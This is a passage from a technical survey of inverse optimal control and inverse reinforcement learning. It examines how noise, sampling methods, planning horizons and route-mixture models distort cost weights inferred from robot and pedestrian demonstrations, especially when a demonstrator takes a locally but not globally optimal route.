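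Levine and Koltun's method performs the curvature test during the fit by keeping H positive definite at every demonstration. A researcher who minimises the residual has to run the test separately. Recent work still relies on the slope alone. For example, *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) assumes approximately locally optimal demonstrations but imposes only the first-order conditions. Passing the curvature test would prove only that a movement is a local minimum. Showing that no other minimum is lower requires a certificate of global optimality.

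### Why noise distorts the residual

The residual is a poor measure of how good a movement is. For two of the costs in the last section's table, the bottom of the valley is 0.1 from the demonstration. Their gradients are (0.4, 0) and (20, 0), so the residuals are 0.16 and 400, while the excess costs are 0.02 and 1. The residual grows with the square of the steepness, so minimising it favours costs that are shallow around the recorded data.

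In the double valley with a = 5, the b that minimises the total residual is the average of 20x(1 − x²) over the recordings. If a camera adds measurement error with standard deviation s to a true position of 0.974, that average approaches

1 − 58s².

The estimate depends on where the noise comes from as well as how much there is. At an error of 0.13 the estimate is zero, and at 0.2 it is −1.3, which again has the wrong sign. But if the scatter comes from the demonstrator and follows the model within the right valley, the same average is 0.96, which is almost correct.

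Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, review the evidence against the inverse KKT method and conclude that researchers should not use it in its current form. In earlier simulations of a two-joint arm, 0.1 degrees of noise was enough to cause large errors in both the weights and the trajectory. They also cite *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) as one of two works that prove the method statistically inconsistent, meaning that with noisy data its estimates need not approach the true weights as the amount of data grows.

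One alternative is to require an estimated movement, rather than the recorded one, to satisfy the KKT conditions. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, treat the recorded actions as noisy versions of actions that meet these conditions exactly, and look for the weights that make the recording most probable. This requires deciding which constraints were active in the intended movement. Trying every combination would take too long, so their algorithm first discards any constraint that would not make the data more probable if it were active.

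### Solving for the weights and the movement together

The traditional way to deal with noise is a two-level search. The outer level proposes weights, the inner level plans the best movement for them, and the outer level adjusts the weights until the planned movement resembles the recording. This is slow because each new set of weights needs a new plan. *3DIOC* (2024) recommends the two-level search for noisy recordings and the KKT residual for clean ones.

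Bečanović and colleagues replaced the inner search with the KKT conditions. Their program adjusts the weights and the movement together, keeping the movement as close as possible to the recording while requiring its KKT residual to be zero. They tested it on one 1.2-second reach by a simulated two-joint arm, using a cost with five features, including joint torque and hand velocity. They added noise to the joint angles at 11 levels per joint, from 0.1 to 10 degrees, and started from random weights. The program took 0.549 seconds on average, 15 times as fast as the two-level search, which took 8.240.

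Inverse optimal control recovered the movement well. The error grew in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.37 degrees across the noise levels. At some noise levels, it returned the wrong weights even though the movement was nearly right. Bečanović and colleagues attribute the wrong weights to features that change together, such as joint velocity and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. An accurate movement is therefore weak evidence that the weights are accurate, even in a problem without obstacles.

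The study did not test trapped demonstrators. It excluded obstacles and all other inequality constraints, and most of its features were convex. Bečanović and colleagues warn that in harder problems the fitted trajectory may be a saddle point or a maximum, though they encountered neither.

If the method were applied to the tabletop, its result would depend heavily on where the search starts. A search that starts from the recorded movement on the right can settle in the valley on the right and treat the demonstrator as locally optimal. A two-level search whose planner always finds the global optimum would compare the recording with a path on the left. To make the two match, it would have to change the weights until the right side had the lower cost, which is the cost shift again. Two programs with the same formula could therefore differ in whether they assume the demonstrator is locally or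 globally optimal.

### Recordings that just miss a constraint

Noise causes a further problem when a movement touches a constraint. A hand may slide along the edge of an obstacle, but a noisy recording will almost never place it exactly on the edge. The inverse KKT method then sets the multiplier λ to zero, as if the obstacle had no influence, and attributes the shape of the path to the cost.

In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) replace the constraint with a penalty in the cost that is zero inside the permitted region and grows in proportion to the violation outside it. If the penalty is at least as steep as the largest multiplier, a solution of the original problem also solves the new one, and they prove that perfect demonstrations then lead to the same weights as before. For noisy demonstrations, they average the penalty over the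 noise, which rounds off its corner by an amount that depends on the noise level. A recorded point just inside the boundary then counts as partly in contact with it.

They compared three methods on a mass attached to a spring, an inverted pendulum and a simple model of a car, each with an upper limit on one control input. The methods were ordinary inverse KKT, truncation and their relaxation. Truncation treats any input recorded above the limit as exactly at the limit, but leaves inputs recorded just below it unchanged. Each test used ten demonstrations and ten repetitions, and the true weights lay between 3 and 10. The table gives the average error in the weights, with noise as a percentage of the mean control input.

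| System | Noise | Inverse KKT | Truncation | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass and spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Car | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Car | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

With almost no noise, all three methods recovered the weights to within about 0.01. At the higher noise levels, the relaxation was far more accurate for the pendulum and the car, while truncation was slightly more accurate for the mass and spring. Rickenbach and colleagues also tested the effect of a modelling error by giving the methods a car length that was wrong by up to 5%. At 5% noise, the relaxation's error was then 0.61, compared with 370.99 for inverse KKT.

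These results show how much a small error about contact can distort the weights, but they do not solve the tabletop problem. The relaxation assumes a permitted region with flat boundaries and no holes, and an obstacle is a hole in that region. Even a version for obstacles would use only the slope at the recorded path, so it could not compare the two sides of the obstacle.

### Learning the obstacle when the cost is known

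In a related problem, the researcher knows the cost and wants to infer the obstacles. The two assumptions about optimality then lead to different maps instead of different weights. For example, the known cost might be path length, and a hand might pass on the right even though the left is shorter. If we assume that the hand took the best permitted path, we have to conclude that something blocks the left. If the hand was actually trapped in a local optimum, we have inferred an obstacle that does not exist, much as we inferred a false penalty when the cost was unknown.

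Chou and colleagues prove that we learn at least as much about the forbidden region by assuming global optimality as by assuming local optimality, if the demonstration is in fact globally optimal and we can test every lower-cost path. We can infer everything from a globally optimal demonstration that we could from a locally optimal one, and also that all lower-cost paths are forbidden. In one of their examples, we can identify a whole area as forbidden under the global assumption but no area under the local one, because a line with no thickness, just touching the paths, would be enough to prevent any small improvement. In another example, the global assumption may lead us to mark permitted positions as forbidden, while the local one does not.

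Chou and colleagues also prove that the local method never marks a safe position as definitely unsafe, or the reverse, if the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and the form of the constraint is known. They could not extend the guarantee to imperfect demonstrations, because nobody knows in general how the size of a KKT violation relates to the excess cost. But they applied the method to five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a robot arm serving drinks. It fitted 15 unknown limits on the arm's position and orientation in 17.2 seconds, and the regions it marked still tended to be conservative.

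Demonstrations of several well-chosen tasks can resolve much of what a single locally optimal path leaves uncertain. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) use the points where demonstrations touch an unknown obstacle, and the direction of its edge at those points, to generate several possible obstacles. They find where the boundary is most uncertain and choose a new start and target so that a short path between them is likely to touch that part of the boundary. They then repeat the process.

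For a simulated wheeled vehicle, the method correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test positions around three different obstacles, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% when starts and targets were chosen at random. For a simulated quadcopter, it correctly classified 99.19% of 27,000 positions, compared with 94.23% for random starts and targets. A demonstrator stuck in a local optimum should do little harm here, because a path that presses against an obstacle's edge shows where the edge is even if there is a shorter way round. However, the method needs the true cost, and the demonstrations in these simulations came from a program that minimised that cost.

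*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* also uses trajectories that the demonstrator did not choose. Its method randomly changes short stretches of each demonstration, predicts the result, and treats the altered movement as forbidden if it would have been better. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.707. An earlier method scored 0.425, even though it had additional data that could include unsafe behaviour.

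The proof behind this rule assumes a globally optimal demonstrator, so it fails for one stuck in a local optimum. In practice this may cause few errors, because small changes usually stay within the demonstrator's basin, where a locally optimal movement has no better permitted neighbour. A larger change could reach a safe, lower-cost route in another basin, which the program would then wrongly mark as forbidden.

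### What a local fit costs in practice

A robot usually needs the inferred cost to plan new movements. If its planner searches every route, it compares local minima whose relative costs the demonstrations did not measure, and it favours those to which the fit has assigned too low a cost.

The risk grows with the number of routes. Suppose each unvisited route really costs 2 more than the demonstrated one, and each inferred difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. A single alternative then looks better than the demonstrated route 16% of the time. With ten alternatives, at least one looks better 82% of the time, so the planner chooses a route that nobody intended. Starting the planner from the demonstrated path and allowing only small improvements avoids this, but the robot then repeats any detour the demonstrator made.

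Researchers could look for such routes by planning with the inferred weights and comparing the result with the data, but according to Bečanović and colleagues, studies that use the inverse KKT method rarely do so. A comparison within the recorded scene would still miss a false valley that has the lowest cost only in a new scene.

Conversely, a local fit discards information when demonstrators have compared the routes. Levine and Koltun concede that their method always treats examples as only locally optimal and makes no use of global optimality when it is present. The amount of information lost depends on the feature. In the two-route example, the choice of side contains about 29% of the available information about the length weight if paths can vary in two independent ways, and about 8% if they can vary in ten. It contains all of the information about the penalty on the left. If a person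 who compares both routes afresh on every trial splits 100 choices evenly, a global fit with a known length weight determines the penalty to within about ±0.4, while the local likelihood leaves it undetermined.

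## When the likelihood is estimated from sampled trajectories

Most methods for continuous movements estimate the partition function Z from a limited number of sampled trajectories. They fall between the local likelihood, which leaves out other basins by design, and the globally normalised likelihood, which includes them all. Which basins such a method includes depends on where its samples fall.

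### Z as an average over samples

To estimate Z, a program draws M trajectories from a distribution q, called the sampler here, and computes

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−C(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. With enough samples, the average approaches Z, as long as the sampler can produce every trajectory that contributes noticeably to Z.

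That condition easily fails on the tabletop. In the two-route example, the short side accounts for about 95% of Z under the true cost. If every sample passes on the long side, the average approaches only the other 5%, which is Z_B for the demonstrator's own basin. The likelihood is then log P(τ | B), the quantity that Levine and Koltun approximate with a Gaussian. The method therefore behaves locally even though it uses the global formula. Nothing in the samples indicates this, because the estimate can be stable while missing most of Z.

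A sampler that rarely visits the short side gives erratic results. Suppose it matches the shape of both valleys but sends only 1% of its samples to the short side. A batch of 100 samples then has a 37% chance of including none from the short side, in which case the estimate is about a twentieth of Z. But each short-side sample has about 2,000 times the weight of a long-side one, so a single one is enough to dominate the average and introduce the cost shift.

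The same recordings can therefore lead to different costs. Suppose the hand takes the long route on every trial, with exactly the scatter that the true length weight of 10 implies. The fit stops when the sampled and observed paths have the same average length, which gives these weights:

| Where the samples fall | Length weight if paths vary in two independent ways | Length weight if they vary in ten |
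|---|---|---|
| Long side only | 10 | 10 |
| Both sides, in the right proportions | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Short side only | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The last row is the worst because the fit has to account for the whole 30% detour as scatter around the short route. A researcher could fit twice, with samplers that start on different sides, to show that the inferred cost depends on the starting side, but the comparison would not show which cost is right.

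### Guided cost learning

The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(−C), but C is the cost the researcher is trying to find. Earlier methods drew samples uniformly or close to the demonstrations, whereas the guided cost learning of Finn and colleagues improves the sampler and the cost together.

The algorithm starts with a controller that is either random or fitted to the demonstrations. It runs the controller to produce a few trajectories, adds them to those from earlier rounds, and updates the cost function using the whole collection. It adjusts the controller towards trajectories that are low-cost under the new function, then repeats. Since the samples come from several controllers, the sampling density q is the average of the controllers' probability densities. A bonus for randomness keeps the controller from settling on a single trajectory.

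Finn and colleagues tested the bonus for randomness and the division by q on a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution they knew. The divergence from that distribution was 273 with the full method, 726 without the bonus, and 9,145 without the division by q, which some earlier work had suggested dropping.

On the tabletop, the sampler would tend to stay on one side. Each controller produces a Gaussian distribution around one average path, and each update can change that distribution only a little. If the controller starts from demonstrations on the long side, it is already near the local minimum there, and small changes do not lead it to the shorter route, so the fit stays local. A random controller might instead settle on the short side first. Its samples there would cost less than the demonstrations, so the fit would raise the cost of the short side. Those samples stay in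 the collection, so even samples drawn early can affect the final cost.

Finn and colleagues noticed that for complex robot skills their learned costs "tend to explain the demonstrations only locally", and attribute this to the choice of sampler. In one test, a robot learned from 30 human demonstrations to pour almonds into a cup, with the sampler starting from the demonstrations. The controller trained alongside the cost got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup. A new controller, optimised from scratch under the same learned cost, got only 34% in, and an earlier method with a fixed sampler got 10%.

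None of these tests shows what happens when the demonstrator is trapped in a local minimum. The simulations included a navigation task modelled on Levine and Koltun's, but the researchers used the same kind of local optimiser to produce the demonstrations and to move the sampler. The demonstrator and the sampler could have settled in the same local minima, which would have hidden any shift in the inferred cost.

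Recent work still uses the sampled estimate. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also draws its samples from the current control policy, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) presents guided cost learning as a standard way to avoid solving the whole control problem each time the cost changes.

After each update, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti's method runs a trajectory solver to find the best movement under the current cost, and uses that movement as the alternative to the demonstration. They compared this with two methods that begin with 20 noisy variations of the demonstration. In one task, a point mass had to pass four obstacles. The demonstration had a true cost of 5,100, and the path produced by the solver-based method's learned cost had a true cost of 6,100. The costs learned by the other two methods produced paths with true costs of 60,000 and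 64,000, and neither path reached the target.

All three methods used the same demonstration, so the example shows how much the inferred cost can depend on the method. The methods also differed in how they limited the weights and accepted updates, so the example does not isolate the sampler's effect. The solver-based method failed too without its extra safeguards.

Solver-based samples are more informative when the demonstration is the best path. If the demonstrator is trapped in a local optimum, the solver may find the shorter route, which would introduce the cost shift. The program accepts new weights only if they bring the solver's path closer to the demonstration in features or cost, and this rule would favour weights that make the solver take the longer route.

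### Chains that stay in their valley

Xu, Xie and colleagues do without a controller in their energy-based inverse optimal control. ("Energy" is the name that physics gives to the quantity called cost here.) They produce samples by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly changes a list of actions u:

u_next = u − (δ²/2) × C′(u) + δ × random noise,

where C′ is the slope of the cost and δ sets the size of the step. The slope term moves the trajectory downhill, and the noise sometimes moves it up. In the limit of small steps, a chain that ran for ever would visit every trajectory in proportion to exp(−C), and its samples would give the global likelihood.

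To get from one basin to another, the chain has to climb the barrier between them through a run of lucky noise. *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews the formula for the average time this takes, which grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. For a cost with one variable, the average number of steps is about

(2/δ²) × 2π / √(C″_valley × |C″_top|) × exp(barrier height),

where C″ is the curvature at the bottom of the valley or the top of the barrier.

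In the double valley from the last section, with a = 5 and b = 1, the barrier is 4.0 above the bottom of the right valley, and the curvature is 37 at the bottom and −20 at the top of the barrier. With δ = 0.1, the chain takes about 2,600 steps on average to cross. Xu, Xie and colleagues run each chain for 64 steps, which would give it about a 2% chance of crossing. Doubling the cost raises the average to about 75,000 steps. A more precise demonstrator implies larger weights, which make the chain less likely to cross.

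The starting point therefore largely determines which basin a short chain samples. The driving study starts its chains from zero steering and acceleration, i.e. driving straight. On the tabletop, the obstacle is slightly to the right of the straight line, so a chain started from that line would probably end up in the left basin. If the demonstrator always went right, this would produce the bottom row of the table. Contrastive divergence, another common procedure, starts each chain at a demonstration and would produce the top row.

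Xu, Xie and colleagues suggest that the noise helps the chain to avoid poor solutions. Their driving results give this only modest support. On the dataset with less interaction between cars, which contains 44,000 recordings of an autonomous vehicle on curved roads in Massachusetts, the errors in predicted position after three seconds were:

| Method | Error in metres |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.023 |
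| Local likelihood with Laplace approximation | 0.987 |
| Sampling replaced by gradient descent | 0.660 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.637 |

Gradient descent provided most of the improvement over the Laplace method, even though it has no noise to move it over a barrier. The improvement must therefore come mainly from something other than crossing between basins.

Research on images, where the same technique is common, shows that short chains can produce good samples from a bad cost. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) reports that chains with different starting points tend to get trapped in different valleys. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) found that chains of about 100 steps produced realistic pictures, but longer chains under the same learned energy produced poor ones, because the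 energy had adapted to the length of the chain. The driving study's recommendation to use the same number and size of steps for prediction as for training suggests a similar effect there.

*MGD* (2026), a paper on generating data from known averages, still describes such chains as prohibitively slow on non-convex energies.

### Comparing only a short stretch ahead

A program can also limit how much of the movement it compares at once. In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) simulate a movement one step at a time. At each step, their program draws many random variations on its current plan for the next K steps and weights them by their cost. It compares the weighted variations with the K-step pieces of the demonstrations that begin at the same time, and updates its estimate of the cost. It then carries out the first action of the weighted average plan and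 starts again from the new state.

A trap affects the result only if both alternatives fit inside the window of K steps. Reaching round the wrong side of a small object may take only a few steps, so the samples can include the better path, and the cost shift appears. Levine and Koltun's skilled driver on a poor route would cause no such shift, because a window of a few seconds covers each turn but not the choice of route.

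The obstacle task lies in between. Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, the window has 20, and the hand moves forward at a steady speed along a parabola. When the window first reaches the middle of the obstacle, the hand has already made 84% of its sideways detour. Small variations on its plan then stay on the same side, so the fit is local. With a window of 100 steps, the program would compare both sides from the start if its random variations were large enough to reach the other side.

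A short window also causes an error even when the demonstrator takes the best route. For example, a hand may swing wide early to clear an obstacle that is still beyond the window. Within the window, going straight would have had a lower cost, so the fit may account for the swing by wrongly assigning low costs to positions off to the side. Levine and Koltun's likelihood avoids this error because it covers the whole movement.

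Xu, Gao and Hsu tested their method on six simulated control tasks and scored it as a fraction of the demonstrator's performance. With exact demonstrations of a hopping robot, it scored 0.95 and the strongest competing method scored 0.96. When strong random noise disturbed the demonstrator's actions, their method scored 0.96 and the strongest competing method scored 0.43. On a car-racing task with camera images as input and no noise, the scores were 0.40 and 0.09, respectively.

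They also varied the window for the hopping robot, whose movements lasted 1,000 steps. A window of 5 steps led quickly to a final score of about 1,100 points, compared with the demonstrator's 3,222. Windows of 20 and 100 steps both reached about 3,080, but the 100-step window needed more than ten times as much simulated experience. Twenty steps were probably enough because hopping repeats the same short cycle. A task with an early choice between two long routes might need a much longer window.

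The noise in these tests was random error around actions the demonstrator meant to be optimal. Xu, Gao and Hsu explicitly exclude demonstrators whose intended actions are suboptimal. They prove that the difference between the states the learned controller visits and those in the demonstrations grows at most linearly with task length. This guarantee is about imitation, so a controller that copies a needless detour satisfies it. The researchers also warn that the learned cost may depend on the optimiser used to find it.

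Later work treats the length of the window as something to learn. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that inferring rewards with a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's can give better results when data are scarce. A longer horizon allows more kinds of behaviour to be optimal under some reward, which makes overfitting easier, while a shorter one makes the resulting plans more short-sighted. In four grid-world tasks, the best horizon was shorter than the true one for every amount of data. They chose it by testing how well each candidate predicted actions left out of the fit. Their demonstrators were optimal, so trapping does not explain the benefit. With a trapped demonstrator, the same test might favour a short horizon simply because the better route lies beyond it.

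Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, add a learned estimate of what happens after the planning window ends. After training on four demonstrations, their simulated car planned at most 3 metres ahead but could reach goals up to 15 times as far away. With one demonstration, a small real car's average distance from the demonstrated path was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.37 metres when they learned the reward without the planner and added the planner afterwards.

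With such an estimate, a trap longer than the window can again affect the inferred cost. But the estimate comes from the planner's own experience, and the learner can get trapped too. In the simulated task, the demonstrators circled near the goal, while a learner could begin by circling near the start. If it did not explore enough, it stayed there, and its estimate contained little information about any route to the goal.

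## Modelling the choice of route separately from the movement

Whether a sampling method shifts the cost depends on which basins its samples reach, and researchers often have little control over that. A mixture model turns this into an explicit assumption, because it has one probability model for the choice of route and another for the movement along it:

P(τ) = P(r) × P(τ | r).

Here r is the route that the trajectory τ takes, usually its homotopy class. The globally normalised likelihood factors in the same way, but the movement cost determines its P(r). In a mixture, P(r) can have its own parameters.

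### When the cost shift disappears

If w stands for the weights of the movement cost and ρ for the parameters of the route model, the log-likelihood of a set of demonstrations is

Σ log P(τ | r, w) + Σ log P(r | ρ).

The second sum does not contain w, so it does not affect the fitted weights. A shorter path on the other side of the obstacle can change ρ but not the fitted cost. If P(r) has to follow from the movement cost, w appears in both sums and the shift in the fitted cost returns.

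A route model can also combine the movement cost with another factor. Suppose the hand in the two-route example takes the long route on the right in 80% of trials, paths can vary in ten independent ways, and the scatter within each side is what the true length weight of 10 would produce. The table compares four models for the log odds of going right, each fitted together with the length weight. The last column gives each model's prediction for a new scene in which both routes are equally long.

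| What determines the log odds of going right | Length weight | Predicted share going right when routes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| A free constant | 10 | 80% |
| The difference in cost times a free multiplier | 10 | 50% |
| The difference in cost plus a free constant | 10 | 99% |
| The difference in cost alone | 7.1 | 50% |

The first three models recover the length weight because each has a free parameter that can account for the choice of side. Their predictions for the new scene differ, and we cannot tell which model is right from recordings of a single scene. In the second model, the fitted multiplier is −0.46, as if this person preferred higher costs.

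The third model is the same as a globally normalised fit with the feature "passes on the left", and its constant of 4.4 is the false penalty from the earlier example. The mixture therefore keeps the penalty but puts it outside the cost, so a robot that minimises only the cost will ignore it.

### Pedestrians who have to pass each other

In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues apply a mixture to people walking. They treat an encounter as one composite trajectory containing everyone's paths, and assume that people cooperate so that all can reach their targets comfortably. The homotopy class of a composite trajectory specifies on which side each person passes every obstacle and every other person.

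The movement cost has five features: travel time, squared acceleration, squared speed, closeness to other people, and closeness to obstacles. Their weights are the same in every homotopy class. The route model has separate weights for three features of a class. The first is the side on which people pass each other, measured by the angle through which the line between two people turns as they walk. The second is how often someone walks through the middle of a group, and the third is the lowest movement cost of any trajectory in the class.

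Route probabilities can therefore depend on the movement cost, but the data determine how strongly. The weight on the minimum trajectory cost works like the free multiplier in the table, and the side feature works much like the free constant.

This link could let the cost shift back in. If a program fitted all the weights at once, each observed choice of route would change a movement weight wₖ in proportion to

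κ × (E[Φₖ] − Φₖ of the cheapest trajectory on the chosen route),

where κ is the multiplier and the average E runs over the cheapest trajectories of all the routes, counted by their probabilities. With a single feature, κ can absorb the whole effect. With several features and several scenes it generally can't, and the ratios between the weights change. Kretzschmar and colleagues avoid this by matching the movement features only to averages within a homotopy class. The fitted cost then influences the route model, but the choice of route does not influence the cost.

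They compute these averages by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats a trajectory as a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the cost. The program gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the resulting trajectory by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Because the slope of the landscape steers the particle, the method finds probable trajectories more efficiently than random changes alone would.

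Like the Langevin chains in the last section, these chains rarely cross from one class to another. They don't have to, because the program starts a separate chain at the best trajectory it finds in each class. If a class contains several local optima, a chain may still miss some of them.

The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles, so the program uses only some of the classes. It builds a graph of the gaps between fixed obstacles, finds the few shortest routes for each person, and adds the option of passing on the opposite side wherever two people would come close. Leaving out a class that nobody used can distort the route probabilities but not the movement weights.

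The data included 81 composite trajectories from one hour of motion capture, in which four people walked between numbered positions and had to read and memorise newspaper articles there so that they would not concentrate on walking. Another 71 trajectories, with three to five people each, came from 12 minutes of recordings at a hotel entrance. In cross-validation, the mixture predicted people's positions more accurately than three other methods.

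Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether the movements were human. They accepted as human 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the mixture's trajectories, 40% of those from an earlier method by the same group, and 35% of those from a model in which pedestrians attract and repel one another like particles.

The earlier method had nearly the opposite problem to the cost shift. It represented each class by its single best trajectory, without scatter, and so underestimated features such as acceleration. To make up the difference, it predicted improbable routes too often. In the two-route example, people who follow the true cost take the long route in 4.7% of trials, and scatter adds 0.1 to the average length when paths can vary in two independent ways. A model without scatter can match that average only by sending 38% of trials the long way, which requires a length weight of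 1.6 instead of 10. A separate route model prevents scatter from affecting the route probabilities in this way.

A model scores well on these tests if it reproduces what people do, including any needless detours. The tests do not show whether the movement weights were right. The route model also has no feature for what a person did on an earlier occasion.

### Different weights for different routes

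*Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) combines a mixture with Levine and Koltun's local likelihood to predict whether a driver will merge in front of another car or behind it. It divides the recorded trajectories into these two groups and fits a separate movement cost to each, since a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. Its route model resembles that of Kretzschmar and colleagues. It uses the lowest cost of a trajectory of each kind and the angle through which the line between the cars turns.

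Separate weights make that last feature hard to interpret. A local fit sets the scale of a cost by how precisely people move, so two groups that differ in precision get costs on different scales. Suppose people on the tabletop have half as much variance on the short route as on the long one. The local fit then gives a length weight of 20 on the short route and 10 on the long one. The cheapest short path costs 20 × 1.0 = 20 and the cheapest long path 10 × 1.3 = 13, so the longer route appears better. The model may still predict choices well, because the weight on this feature can adapt, but its costs no longer show which route was better for the demonstrator. Shared weights avoid this problem if people want the same things on both routes.

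Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, also fit separate weights, but for each kind of behaviour instead of each homotopy class. They point out that topology cannot distinguish tailgating from keeping a safe distance. In their task, a person and a robot cross paths, and the person's two kinds of behaviour are going first and letting the robot go first. They set the probability of each equal to the person's belief about whether the robot intends to give way, which depends on how the robot has been moving and on any signal it has sent.

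Che and colleagues fitted the weights to four people, who each walked 64 times with a robot that gave way and 64 times with one that did not. The walkers knew which to expect, so the researchers did not have to guess the kind of behaviour from the path. In some test walks, the model at first predicted the wrong side of a fixed obstacle. The researchers explain that the two sides were almost equally good, and the predictions improved once the person had started to turn.

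A further experiment with 12 people shows how much a choice of route can depend on something other than the effort of walking. The robot could announce its intention through a wearable vibrating device. When the robot meant to go first, people cut in front of it in 50% of trials if they could judge its intention only from its motion, but in 11% if it could also send vibrations. The signal changed what people could expect the robot to do without making either path longer or more tiring. This gave them a good reason to change their route, which a person acting out of habit does not have.

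With this type of mixture, a demonstrator trapped in a local optimum can still distort the inferred cost. A single kind of behaviour can include paths on both sides of a fixed obstacle, and Che and colleagues deliberately give some probability to paths in other homotopy classes. If someone who has priority keeps walking the longer way round a table, a likelihood normalised over paths on both sides will shift the cost weights for that behaviour. To prevent this, the model has to separate the basins that the demonstrator failed to compare.

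### A coarse graph for the route

In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues separate the route from the details for a different reason. Levine and Koltun expand the cost around the demonstration, but a new scene has no demonstration to expand around. The robot has to choose a starting path itself, and a poor choice can lead to a movement that no person would find acceptable. Byravan and colleagues argue that planners usually go wrong in the coarse form of a movement, such as the direction of approach or the way between obstacles, while existing optimisers handle smoothness well.

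For each start and goal, their program samples 210,000 positions of the arm around the straight line between them and connects each position to its 15 nearest neighbours to form a graph. It replaces every demonstration with a nearby path through this graph and then fits a cost with about 100 features by the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on a road map. In a new scene, the program builds another graph, picks promising paths under the learned cost, and refines them with a local optimiser that minimises the same cost plus a penalty on jerky movement.

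They tested this on two robot arms with seven joints each. Four people guided the arms by hand, giving about 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks. In the hardest task, the arm had to carry a cup of water upright without passing over a laptop or other electronics. The table gives the results in scenes that were not used for fitting.

| Path | Average tilt of the cup | Share of the path above electronic items |
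|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 7.4° | 2.1% |
| Planner that only avoids obstacles | 18.2° | 17.3% |
| Cheapest graph path, not refined | 9.9° | 11.1% |
| Refined from the cheapest graph path | 5.4° | 4.3% |
| Refined from random paths | 5.5° | 3.1% |
| Refined from several sampled graph paths | 5.3° | 1.2% |

The refined paths kept the cup more upright than the people had. Starting from random paths worked nearly as well as starting from graph paths. So once the program had learned a good cost, finding a reference trajectory was less of a problem here than one would expect from the argument.

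Byravan and colleagues also report that a purely local inverse method failed to converge, and they expect Levine and Koltun's method to have similar trouble. However, the method they tried matches the features of the demonstrations to those of paths from a local optimiser. It does not use the curvature around the demonstration, so its failure is only weak evidence about the local likelihood.

Their approach does not prevent the cost shift. A single cost determines both the route and the details of the movement, and the partition function includes every path through the graph, so a habitual detour would distort the cost that the local optimiser then uses. Unlike a mixture, the graph divides only the search for a path and does not explain the choice of route separately from the movement along it.

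A penalty on other homotopy classes can make the shift worse. Suppose a program plans a path with a single cost and adds a penalty to the fitting error whenever that path passes a pedestrian on a different side from the demonstration. The penalty pushes the weights further towards values that make the planner take the demonstrated side. This is useful if the demonstrator took the longer route to avoid walking between two people in conversation, but it strengthens the false preference if the demonstrator was trapped in a local optimum. Keeping the planner on the demonstrated side throughout the fit would have the opposite effect, because the fit would never compare the demonstration with the shorter route.

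### Imitating the choice of route without inferring a cost

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of maximum entropy learning to infer a map of rewards around moving people. Two papers from October 2026 treat the route as a separate decision, as a mixture does, but do not infer a cost.

In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program calculates the available passages from the positions of nearby obstacles. One neural network chooses a passage and another turns the choice into a step. The researchers trained both on about 10,000 paths from a planner that could see the whole map. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 96.5% of tests with familiar numbers of obstacles and 95.2% of tests on new maps. A rule that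 always took the passage nearest the goal succeeded in 79.2% and 66.7% respectively, so the demonstrations contained information about routes that was missing from the local geometry.

The network that chooses a passage also takes its previous choice as input, which helps it keep to one route. During training, that input is the demonstrator's previous passage. Successive steps along a path usually share a passage, so the network can learn to repeat the previous passage whether or not the demonstrator had a good reason to stay with it.

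Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, imitate a vehicle-planning program that is designed to persist with its earlier choices. For up to four obstacles at a time, the program plans a path for each of the 16 combinations of sides and compares the paths using a known cost function. It then keeps its previous combination unless the lowest-cost one is clearly better. Except when costs are very small, it may keep a combination whose cost is up to 22% above the lowest. Inferring a cost from the vehicle's movements alone would therefore present the same problem as inferring one from a person who repeats an old choice.

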